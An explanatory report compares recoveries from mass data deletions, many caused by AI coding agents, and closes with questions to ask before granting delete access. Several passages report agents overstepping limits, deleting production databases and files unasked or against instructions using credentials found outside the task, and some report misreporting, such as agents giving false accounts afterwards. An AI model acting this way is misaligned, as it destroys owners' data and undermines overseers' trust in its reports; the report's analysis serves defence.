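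The daily snapshots of the database also disappeared. Grigorev asked AWS for help and paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS confirmed that the snapshots he could normally see were gone, but found one he couldn't see and restored it within 24 hours. He rebuilt the database from that snapshot and checked that the table of students' answers still had 1,943,200 rows. The count is good evidence that the table was nearly complete, though a daily snapshot could lack the last few hours of work.

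Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out, so a lack of expertise didn't cause his mistake. According to Fortune (2026), he later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental companies, use for bookings, payments and customer records. Railway hosted its database. The most detailed account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the following day.

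PocketOS was using the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's test environment, called staging, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that programs use to send requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

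The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway's system deleted the volume, along with the backups tied to it, without asking for confirmation. The operation took nine seconds. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane called this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The deletion request is better evidence. It specified a volume but no environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging.

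Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

In the meantime, PocketOS restored the old backup, which got the software running again but lacked the last three months of bookings. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined PocketOS in those three months were also missing from its database, though the payment company Stripe was still charging them. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix.

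On Sunday, Railway recovered the deleted data, which made most of that work unnecessary.

### When the PocketOS deletion happened and how long recovery took

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he also referred to 23 April as the day before the deletion. The report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, the day Crane posted.

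When Crane wrote his post, he had waited more than 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane and Cooper both say in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the data was back 30 minutes after Cooper contacted Crane on Sunday. Accounts of the recovery mention both figures, but neither is the full recovery time.

The whole recovery therefore took about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement of the recovery dated Monday 27 April. The difference is probably due to time zones, since a message sent on Sunday evening in America would appear as Monday in Britain. The recovery would then have come roughly 48 to 60 hours after the deletion.

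| Clock | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Time to delete | 9 seconds |
| Time to notice | Under 10 minutes |
| Time to first restored service | About 30 hours at most, with data three months old |
| Time to full restoration | About two days |
| Data loss window | Apparently small, but Railway hasn't given the age of the copy |

The two days may not cover the whole recovery. PocketOS's customers had used the old copy over the weekend, so somebody probably had to merge their new entries with the recovered database. Railway wrote that PocketOS was back "with all their data", but didn't describe a merge.

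Railway needed half an hour to restore the data once Cooper and Crane were in contact, so most of the two days went on finding out whether a usable copy existed and getting the right person to restore it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's explanation for Railway, suggests one reason. The deletion had also removed the backups' entries from Railway's system, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. This may also have misled Railway's support staff.

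Publicity may also have helped. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April. Crane later said that Cooper "stepped in fast" as soon as he found out, but the post already quotes Cooper's first reply, so Cooper knew about the deletion by Saturday. A customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

It isn't quite clear which copy Railway used. Railway keeps scheduled backups for customers who switch them on, and "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Its post implies both that the disaster backups saved PocketOS and that the scheduled ones were only hidden, not deleted. Either copy was independent of the token the agent used but still depended on Railway, so PocketOS would have been in trouble if Railway had lost its own systems or refused to help.

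### Railway's 48-hour delay and its limits

Before the accident, Railway kept a volume recoverable for 48 hours if a person deleted it through the dashboard (a soft delete). If a program deleted it through the API, the interface for automatic requests, the deletion took effect immediately (a hard delete). AI agents often work through the API, so their deletions were more likely to be hard deletes.

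Railway changed the API that week so that every deletion made through it can be undone for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. If an agent sent the same request now, Crane could undo it within minutes of noticing.

The delay is short compared with the 14 days Atlassian chose for deleted sites. It would have been enough for Crane, who noticed almost immediately. But if an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, 65 hours have passed and it is too late to undo the deletion.

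The delay also applies only to deletions that go through Railway. It didn't protect a later customer, docrocket-mad, who lost the contents of a live database and asked Railway for help about 20 minutes later in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The database held the booking, customer and financial records of a business that ran science classes for children in Atlantic Canada. The customer didn't mention an AI agent.

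`DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` deletes a group of tables, along with anything else in the database that depends on them. PostgreSQL runs the command inside the customer's volume, so Railway's system receives no deletion request that it could delay or undo. The reply on Railway's forum called this a "completely different scenario" from PocketOS, because the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway couldn't reverse it unless the customer had made backups.

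That explains why the 48-hour delay didn't help, but not why the disaster backups didn't. A copy of the volume from the previous night should contain the tables, regardless of how they were deleted the next day. The customer made this argument, quoting Railway's statement that it keeps such backups for everyone. Railway replied only that the safeguards covered events in its infrastructure. It may not keep these copies in a form that lets it restore one customer's database to an earlier day, or it may reserve them for its own failures. Customers can't plan around these backups without knowing which is true.

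The customer had saved the database's folder before restarting anything, and was trying to extract records from its log. This is point-in-time recovery without the full backup it normally starts from. The log keeps only recent changes, so a booking from last week is more likely to be recoverable than a customer record from last year. The customer closed the request without reporting how much data they recovered.

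### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

The next case involved a personal website, so the damage was smaller, but the owner didn't get everything back. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, while reworking pages that compared software tools. The agent had permission to read the code, run commands and fix database problems. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit.

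The agent used Prisma, a program that manages a database's structure. Prisma records each change to the structure, such as adding a table, in a file called a migration. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. To compare them, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the migrations.

The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it as designed and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparisons and all the users, reviews and likes. The blog post and API key tables themselves were lost because the old migrations didn't include them.

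The agent destroyed the database within ten minutes. It then stopped and told the developer that the database was gone and that this was its fault. That was more useful than the wrong answer Replit's agent gave Lemkin, because the developer could start looking for copies immediately.

The developer recovered part of the data from backups and found more in other places, but still had to rebuild some of the site and re-enter content. Antipov gives no recovery time. He writes that most of the information was recoverable, which suggests that some wasn't.

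This deletion would have been hard to catch by watching for dangerous commands, because a filter that blocks `DROP TABLE` or `rm` would let through a command named `diff`, which normally does no harm. The danger came from the address the agent supplied. An agent without the password to the live database couldn't have made this mistake.

### Files on personal computers, autumn 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. That is about 468 files a second. At that rate, a person who stopped it after ten seconds would have saved nine-tenths of the files. But few people would understand what was happening that quickly, and an agent's user may not be watching the screen.

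Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The cause of the deletion was a Windows junction, a folder that leads to another folder elsewhere on the disk. For example, if the test copy's `data` folder is a junction to the live project's `data` folder, a program that empties the first also empties the second, even though it seems to be working only inside the test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same explanation.

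The developer later deleted the Reddit post that described this, so the story is hard to confirm. It is unknown how much of the project the developer recovered.

The most recent case, on 4 November 2026, ended better. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps copies of files online. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported on 6 November that he had them back, so recovery took at most two days.

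Dropbox's current copy of a folder behaves like a replica, but the service also keeps older versions and deleted files for a limited time. Cross points out that Claude could delete the files in Baude's folder but couldn't reach that history. If Baude had also given Claude access to his Dropbox account, the history might not have been safe.

### The Challenge, October 2026

In October 2026 news sites around the world reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, says that a person deleted it.

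The newspaper Aftonbladet first reported the story on 14 October, citing unnamed sources. They said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to a server holding the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

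TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TV4 also said that no AI was involved, as Priestley reports, so it didn't mean that an employee had carelessly given an agent access. TV4 could have been protecting itself or Mastiff, but an investigation backed by a named programme director is better evidence than anonymous sources. This case therefore shouldn't count as a deletion by an AI agent unless new evidence emerges.

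Whether or not an AI agent deleted the season, nobody could restore the finished episodes because the backup had failed, as at Pixar during *Toy Story 2*. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the whole season again. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) reports hundreds of days of lost work, presumably spread across several editors.

The season was due to start on 22 November, about five weeks after the news broke, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). TV4 moved it to 2027, a delay of at least 40 days. Like Alaska's paper forms, the raw footage lets people redo the work, but it isn't a copy of that work.

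### Full, partial and no recovery

| Case | Time to delete | What people recovered from | Recovery time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Unknown | Replit's rollback | Unknown | Full, as far as is known |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Unknown | A hidden AWS snapshot | About a day | Full or nearly full |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Backups held by Railway | About two days | Full, according to Railway |
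| Claude Opus 5 and a personal site, July 2026 | Within 10 minutes | Backups and other sources | Unknown | Partial |
| 48,218 project files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| William Baude, November 2026 | Unknown | Dropbox's history | Two days at most | Full |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (no AI, says TV4) | Unknown | Raw footage | Still under way in December 2026 | No recovery of the edited season |

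None of the six agent cases is known to have ended with nothing recovered. The only case in the table known to have ended that way is *The Challenge*, and an agent probably didn't cause it. The deletion of the 48,218 files could be another if the developer had no backup.

We can't tell from these cases how often people recover from a deletion by an agent, because we only know about the ones that somebody posted about or a journalist reported. A company that restores a table in five minutes has little reason to announce it, which makes agents look more destructive than they are. A company that loses its customers' data for good may have strong reasons to keep quiet, so recovery also looks easier than it is.

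Larger collections have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the danger looks serious. Its cases can still be real and show what kinds of mistake happen. But they aren't a random sample, and calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

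Incident collections can also preserve an early report after the facts have changed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but omits the recovery on Sunday. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, although AWS restored it. The report in the AI Incident Database likewise ends with PocketOS rebuilding its records by hand. A count of permanent losses based on these entries would wrongly include at least two cases in which the data was recovered.

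### The agent's conduct or the access people gave it

One view is that the agents were at fault. The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume without being asked to, using a credential it had found in an unrelated file. Crane says PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules and was paying for the best model available. A client would blame a contractor who behaved like that. The agent at Replit ignored an instruction to change nothing, and the one that deleted 48,218 files had been told to stay inside a test copy.

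Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised protections against destructive commands. He points to an earlier case in which an agent deleted files after the user told it not to run anything. Cursor's planning mode was supposed to stop agents from changing anything until the user approved, and in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in that mode.

The other view is that people gave the agents too much access and kept too few independent copies. Antipov takes this view of the July case, in which the developer had let an agent run commands on a live database without restricted permissions or a step for human approval. At DataTalks.Club, the agent had warned against sharing the infrastructure, and Grigorev approved the command that destroyed it. People make similar mistakes with the same access, as GitLab's engineer did when he emptied the wrong server in 2017.

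The PocketOS case is harder to judge because both views fit. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and said much less about his own company. PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane says the warning was buried.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Railway replied that it has narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admitted that its website didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the agent from deleting the production volume. But these limits restrict only where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could do nothing except change domains. Of the token types Railway describes,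 only the one for outside apps offers detailed permissions of that kind.

The agent's conduct better explains why PocketOS's volume was deleted on that particular Friday, while the agent's access and the state of the backups better explain why recovery took two days instead of a few minutes. Both matter to someone who wants fewer deletions, but someone planning a recovery can rely only on access and backups. PocketOS's written rules didn't stop the agent, and neither PocketOS nor Railway could retrain Claude Opus 4.6, but within days Railway changed how its own API handled delete requests.

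## What determined how long recovery took

The table compares the main cases, with every time counted from the start of the deletion. AI agents did the deleting in the last six. A dash means there seems to be no public figure.

| Case | Time to delete | Time to notice | Surviving copy | Time to full restoration | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toy Story 2*, about 1998 | – | While it was running | Three incomplete copies | About 12 days | Several per cent of the files |
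| Alaska, 2006 | – | – | Paper originals | At least 6 weeks | None |
| Sidekick, 2009 (cause disputed) | – | – | Probably the damaged system itself | At least 19 days | Some contacts and photos, according to users |
| Google Music, 2012 | About a month | About a month | Tapes, Google's music store, users' computers | More than 6 weeks | – |
| GitLab, 2017 | Seconds | Seconds | A snapshot made for testing | Almost 19 hours | About 6 hours of work |
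| Kyoto University, 2021 | 43 hours | Within 2 days | A backup, for 10 of 14 groups | – | About 28 terabytes |
| Atlassian, 2022 | 23 minutes | 39 minutes | Backups | 12½ days, but over 3 weeks for 57 customers | Up to 5 minutes of work |
| UniSuper, 2024 | – | – | Backups inside and outside Google | About 2 weeks | None |
| *The Challenge*, 2026 | – | – | Raw footage only | Unfinished in December 2026 | The edited season |
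| Replit and SaaStr, 2025 | – | – | Replit's rollback | – | None known |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | – | – | A hidden AWS snapshot | About a day | Little or none |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | Railway's backups | About 2 days | None, according to Railway |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Under 10 minutes | When the agent reported it | Backups and other sources | – | Part of the content |
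| 48,218 project files, 2026 | 103 seconds | – | – | – | – |
| William Baude, 2026 | – | – | Dropbox's history | 2 days at most | None |

Every known recovery from a deletion by an agent took two days or less, faster than most of the other recoveries. The difference probably comes from how much there was to rebuild. In each case the agent had deleted one company's database or one person's files, while Atlassian had to restore 883 sites. GitLab, which lost a single database when a person typed the wrong command, was back within a day.

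The speed of a deletion explains little about how long recovery took. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds and needed two days to recover it, while Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes and led to almost two weeks of recovery work. A slow deletion gives staff a chance to save the remaining data, but it doesn't make the deleted data easier to restore.

### Noticing, finding, rebuilding and checking

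Recovery time has four parts: noticing the deletion, finding a usable copy, rebuilding the service from it and checking the result. These can overlap, as when Atlassian checked the first sites it had rebuilt while it was still rebuilding others.

Noticing took the longest in the Google Music case, about 30 of the 44 days. Google has since suggested an alarm that goes off when total deletions across all users reach ten times their 95th percentile. If a music service deletes no more than 20,000 tracks on 95% of days, the alarm would go off at 200,000. This might not have worked in 2012. The program's first run wrongly removed hundreds of thousands of tracks, but it was meant to delete very large numbers, so the total might not have looked unusual.

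Checking that data is consistent with itself can reveal a deletion of any size. Google Drive regularly checks that the files listed in people's folders still have contents. Gmail runs similar checks every day, and its developers expect them to reveal new inconsistencies within 24 hours. The checks use a significant part of Gmail's computing power, so a small company might not be able to afford similar ones.

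PocketOS spent nearly all of its two-day recovery finding a copy of the data, and the restoration itself took half an hour. At GitLab, rebuilding took at least 15 of the 19 hours. Faster disks would have saved GitLab most of a day and PocketOS a few minutes at best. A direct line to someone at the hosting company who could look for hidden backups would have saved PocketOS much more time than GitLab.

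Pixar lost about ten of its twelve days because it checked too little at first and then had to check a great deal.

### Estimating the rebuilding time

When staff have to restore many similar things, they can estimate the time with a simple formula:

> Rebuilding time = (number of units × hours per batch) ÷ (batch size × parallel streams)

A unit might be a site, a file or a tape, and a stream is a team or machine that works on its own batches. Pixar's weekend of checking had twelve people as the streams, so the formula gives 30,000 × 8 ÷ (500 × 12), or 40 hours per person.

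Atlassian's original method took 48 hours to restore a batch of up to 60 sites. At that rate, restoring all 883 sites would take 883 × 48 ÷ 60, or about 706 hours. That is about 29 days running one batch at a time, or 15 days running two at a time. Atlassian's estimate of three weeks falls between the two.

Atlassian restored about 12 sites a day by creating new sites, and about 200 a day once it began restoring the old sites in place. At those rates, restoring all 883 would have taken more than ten weeks by the first method and four and a half days by the second. But counting sites makes the first method look much slower than it was, because the sites restored that way were much larger. The 12 a day also includes the days that engineers spent writing their programs.

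Counting users works better here. Early on, about 5% of the affected users got their sites back each day. At that rate, restoring everyone would have taken 20 days, which is close to Atlassian's estimate. The later method restored an average of about 12% of the affected users a day from 14 to 17 April, a rate that would have restored everyone in about eight days. The formula works only if the units take roughly equal effort. If they vary a lot, it is better to estimate the large ones separately.

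A site took about 12 hours to restore in place, so by the same formula, restoring 200 a day meant working on about 100 at once. Each site also had to pass through Atlassian's checks. If engineers can rebuild 200 sites a day but their colleagues can check only 100, restoring 883 takes almost nine days, and rebuilding faster doesn't shorten that.

Adding parallel streams can greatly shorten recovery. In an example from Google, one program reading 700 petabytes at 300 megabytes a second would need about 80 years. Ten thousand programs reading equal shares at that speed would need less than three days. This works only if the data is already divided up and the programs don't compete for the same disks. GitLab had one database on one slow set of disks, so it couldn't speed up the copying this way.

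Real recoveries usually take longer than the formula predicts, because staff need time to prepare and the last few units are often the hardest. Atlassian, for example, took three days to restore its first sites. Google expected to read the Google Music tapes in two days, but by then it had only 74% of the files and had to wait for tapes that the storage company had left behind.

### Why some recoveries took longer than others

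The amount of data poorly explains how long recovery took. *Toy Story 2* was about 10 gigabytes, according to The Next Web, and took twelve days to recover. Google Music's engineers read 1.5 petabytes from tape, 150,000 times as much, and users had those songs back a week after the first complaint. The amount did matter at GitLab, because 300 gigabytes had to be read from very slow disks.

Whether people got their data back depended on whether they had an independent copy. UniSuper, Atlassian, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Baude all had a copy that the deletion couldn't reach, and they recovered everything or nearly everything. Atlassian says its backups were immutable, meaning no script could have changed them. At Kyoto, four research groups lost their files because the backup program had copied the deletion.

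The Sidekick is the main exception. Microsoft recovered most of the data even though the failure had also damaged the backup. Alaska's officials also recovered without a usable backup of the 2006 records, but the paper forms were in effect an independent copy.

Having independent backups explains much less about how quickly a company recovered. Atlassian and UniSuper had excellent backups and took about two weeks, while GitLab recovered in 19 hours using a snapshot it happened to have.

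Practice seems to help, though the evidence comes mostly from Google. Its rehearsals let it accurately forecast the Gmail recovery of 2011. Earlier exercises had also taught its technicians that loading tapes by hand was hundreds of times faster for a huge restoration than using the supplier's robots, and they used this knowledge when restoring Google Music. Atlassian had to restore hundreds of sites together, but it had practised restoring only single sites and whole databases.

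GitLab's recovery is evidence against this explanation, because nobody there had tested the backups and it was still faster than Atlassian's or UniSuper's. Restoring one database is simple enough for skilled engineers to work out during the night. Practice probably matters more when many teams have to do the work in the right order. Even with Google's extensive practice, the Gmail incident left data unavailable for four days. Google considers that too long, and suggests 24 hours as the limit for such services.

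Lost settings and identifiers explain much of the delay at Atlassian and UniSuper. UniSuper had to restore networks and security rules before it could use its backups. Atlassian's recovery comes closest to an experiment, because the same staff restored sites from the same backups, first with new site IDs and then with the old ones. Users got their sites back more than twice as fast with the old IDs, though practice and quicker checks also helped.

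DataTalks.Club lost its network, servers and load balancers as well as its database, but recovered in about a day. Terraform could rebuild these systems from Grigorev's written description, and there were far fewer of them than at UniSuper. Losing settings is therefore much less serious when a program can restore them from a current description. The *Toy Story 2* recovery was slow even though no such settings were missing.

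Pixar's files came from many different dates, and the delay came from not knowing which ones to trust. The same problem probably slowed the Sidekick recovery, since Ho attributed the slow pace partly to care over the data. PocketOS instead put a three-month-old copy into use within about 30 hours, which let it reopen but left the rental companies without recent bookings. GitLab's engineers knew exactly when their snapshot was taken, and they needed only about an hour after the database came back to finish repairs and check that everything worked.

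Getting data back depends mainly on which copies survive and whether somebody finds them. How long it takes depends on how many separate pieces staff have to rebuild, whether they have tools to do it in bulk, and how hard it is to check the result. Saving more data and recovering it faster may therefore require different changes. After its accident, GitLab began taking snapshots every hour instead of once a day. If it had done this earlier, it would have lost at most an hour of work instead of six, but copying the snapshot from the same slow disks would have taken just as long.

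### What studies of outages add

Larger studies can show whether these cases are typical, though none described here focuses on mass deletion. The broadest, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), draws on 1,247 news stories and company reports and covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services between 2009 and 2015.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
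| Data loss, as a share of the effects | 2% |
| Restoring data, as a share of the fixes they could identify | 14% |
| Human error, as a share of the known causes | 4% |
| Outages with a known cause | 40% |
| Outages with a known fix | 24% |

The study suggests that outages rarely involve data loss and are rarely caused by human error. Human error made up 4% of all recorded causes, but one outage can have several causes, and human error contributed to 14 of the 242 outages with a known cause, or almost 6%. In one of them, an operator returned repaired storage machines to service without switching on their protection, and the system wiped the machines.

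The 6% figure may be too low for mistakes like the one at Atlassian, because Gunawi and colleagues discuss a similar mistake, an upgrade script that accidentally reinstalled machines holding live data, under upgrades. They comment that automation reduces human error but moves mistakes into the automation. A deletion by an AI agent would be just as hard to classify, since a person supplied the access and a program sent the command.

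Other studies classify causes differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *Are you being served*, a paper on repair times for smaller companies, summarises Li and colleagues' survey of 78 cloud outages. In that survey, "system issues", which included human error, were among the most common causes. In the 19 recoveries that Google studied, the most common user-visible data losses came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records.

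Microsoft researchers had access to internal records, which avoid some of the problems with news reports. The Morning Paper's *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) describes their study of severe Azure incidents over six months of 2018. Software bugs caused 112 of them, around 40%, and some of these never affected an outside customer, so a collection of news stories would have missed them.

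Gunawi and colleagues grouped the outages by cause and found median downtimes ranging from 1.5 to 24 hours. Human error had the fifth-longest median of the 14 groups. Most of the known recovery times in the comparison table are longer than 24 hours, so these mass deletions took unusually long to repair, even compared with outages that made the news.

The cause of an outage is a weak predictor of how long it will last. For almost every cause, the shortest outage lasted an hour or less and the longest lasted more than 50 hours. That fits the comparison table, where an operator's mistake led to 19 hours of work at GitLab and about two weeks at UniSuper.

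Gunawi and colleagues also asked why services failed even though they had spare equipment. A failure in detecting the fault, in switching to the spare or in the spare itself was enough to cause an outage. Sometimes the same bug disabled the original and its spares because they ran the same software. In another case, recovery took longer because staff hadn't had enough training for a particular kind of power failure. Both findings support the explanations based on independence and practice, and they come from a much larger set of cases.

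Recovery may have become slower over time. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2020* (2020) reports that recovery times were getting longer, and that more outages were coming from computer systems and networks and fewer from power failures. It relies on public reports and the institute's own surveys, so part of the change could come from what companies chose to report.

### Why the table can't give a recovery rate

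At least some data was recovered in most of the cases in the comparison table, but this doesn't show that most mass deletions are recoverable. The table includes these cases because somebody described them in detail, usually a company that survived and decided to publish an account, or a victim who could attract attention.

Publicly known cases can overstate or understate the share of deletions that destroy data for good. Suppose there are 1,000 accidental deletions in a year. Staff recover the data within an hour in 900 cases and after several days in 80, and the data is lost for good in the other 20. If 1% of the quick recoveries, 20% of the slow ones and 10% of the permanent losses become public, there are 27 known cases: 9 quick, 16 slow and 2 permanent. Permanent losses then make up 7% of known cases but only 2% of all deletions. If the owners of the lost data all keep quiet, permanent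 losses make up none of the known cases. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so the known cases can't be used to calculate the true share.

Public data on outages in general has the same weakness. One social media service had about 23 outages a year in Gunawi and colleagues' data, far more than any other. The company had disclosed most of them in its own press releases, so its openness made it look the least reliable. Uptime Institute found that many organisations had become wary of giving precise causes. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), which analysed outage reports from 2020, left Amazon's cloud service out of its comparison of causes because Amazon had given a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

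Lists of deletions by agents often leave out the recovery as well. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, for instance, mentions an agent that deleted 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure, but not whether the owner got them back. Prisma makes database software and uses these stories to promote its own protections, and for that purpose the deletion matters more than the recovery.

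A Railway customer whose data loss doesn't become news may be told that it is permanent. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used the same `volumeDelete` request on the wrong volume and lost a live database. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had any copy from before the deletion. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

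Abdelwahab wrote later that month that Railway kept disaster backups whether or not a customer had set up any. If that was already true on 13 April, Railway may have had a copy of this database. The employee's reply doesn't mention one, but it refers to a duplicate thread, where the customer may have got more help. Railway's forum software later marked the request as "solved" because nobody had posted for a while, so anyone counting solved requests would record it as a success.

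Slow deletions are probably missing from the table too. Google distinguishes 24 kinds of data loss by cause, by whether they affect many users or few, and by whether they are sudden or gradual. Nearly all the cases in the table were sudden. If a program deletes a few old records every day, the owner may not notice until the last good backup has expired, if at all.

The table may make independent copies look less useful for a fast recovery than they are, because of which cases become public. If quick recoveries and total losses both tend to go unreported, the known cases will mostly be companies with good backups and long recoveries, such as Atlassian and UniSuper.

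Unreported deletions are less of a problem for explanations drawn from a single case. Slow disks delayed GitLab's recovery, regardless of how many other companies didn't disclose their own deletions. To find the share of deletions that end in recovery, a hosting company would have to count every request to restore deleted data, including the ones it turned down. No such count seems to be public.

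## Judging what an agent with the same access could destroy

Before giving an AI agent delete access, a person can check most of the factors that made past recoveries quick, slow or impossible. Nobody knows how often people recover from mass deletions, so there are no odds to look up.

### Six questions before granting access

1. What can these credentials delete? This depends on what the system accepts, not on what the task needs. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, but an agent used it to delete a database. The simplest test is to log in with the agent's credentials and list everything they open. The list should include any other passwords and tokens that the agent could read on the same machine.

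2. Can they also delete the backups? It is safest to try this on a spare volume: back it up, delete it with the agent's credentials and see whether the backup is still there. Version histories need the same test. Git, which many developers use to keep old versions of their code, stores its history in a folder inside the project. An agent that can delete the project can therefore delete the history too, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out.

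3. Does any route skip the waiting period? Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, used to cover the website but not the API. Staff should try every route open to the agent, including the command line and the database itself, because an agent may not take the one that a person would.

4. Has anyone rehearsed a restore of this size? Atlassian had often restored single sites but never hundreds together. If an agent can reach 300 customers' data, staff should know how long 300 restores take, or at least have timed a batch of 20. They can practise on artificial data.

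5. Who would notice, and how soon? It may not be the agent. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. People noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but they might do worse with a job that runs overnight. A 48-hour waiting period is no use if nobody looks for three days.

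6. Who holds a copy outside? The copy has to survive the loss of the whole account, and somebody has to know how to get it back. Its age matters too, as PocketOS found with its three-month-old copy.

The last question matters more than the best-known cases suggest. The owners recovered their data in four of the six agent deletions described earlier. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and among the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss, with the owner losing everything affected in 23% and part of it in 17%. Another 29% took a lot of work to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

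That 40% is probably too high for deletions in general, because some of the permanent harm was leaked passwords, which no backup can undo, and people rarely report quick recoveries. But the collection covers agents working on people's own computers, where no hosting company keeps a spare copy, so permanent loss may actually be more common there.

If an agent's credentials can delete the backups and no copy exists elsewhere, one wrong command can destroy the data for good, and few tasks are worth that risk. An agent can often do the useful part of a clean-up without delete access by listing what it would remove and leaving the deletion to a person. This helps only if the person checks the list, which nobody did at Atlassian.

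### The case that agents change little

Agents use the same commands and permissions as scripts. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system carried out the PocketOS deletion just as it would have for an automatic deployment script. An agent can't delete a backup that none of its credentials can reach, however badly it misunderstands its task. On this view, a company that has protected itself well against its own scripts needs few new protections against agents.

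Events in July 2026 seem to support this. Several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or databases (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). Matt Shumer lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up, and Bruno Lemos lost a live database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" without being told to. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that all the reported deletions happened in full-access mode, and none happened when the agent had to ask for approval or was in a sandbox, which limits the files it can reach.

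Vaughan doesn't say how many people used each mode, though. If most people who leave an agent to work alone choose full access, most deletions would happen in that mode even if the sandbox prevented none. A sandbox also leaves the files the agent is working on exposed, because the agent has to be able to change them. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes a case in which an agent deleted project files its sandbox allowed it to change.

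*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested the same models in different products. The researchers gave agents 500 harmless tasks and counted how often the agents did something the user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asked for a quick tidy of a folder with five files. Two were junk, but a third, `.env.old`, held the only copy of a live system's passwords. Agents in three of the four products deleted it.

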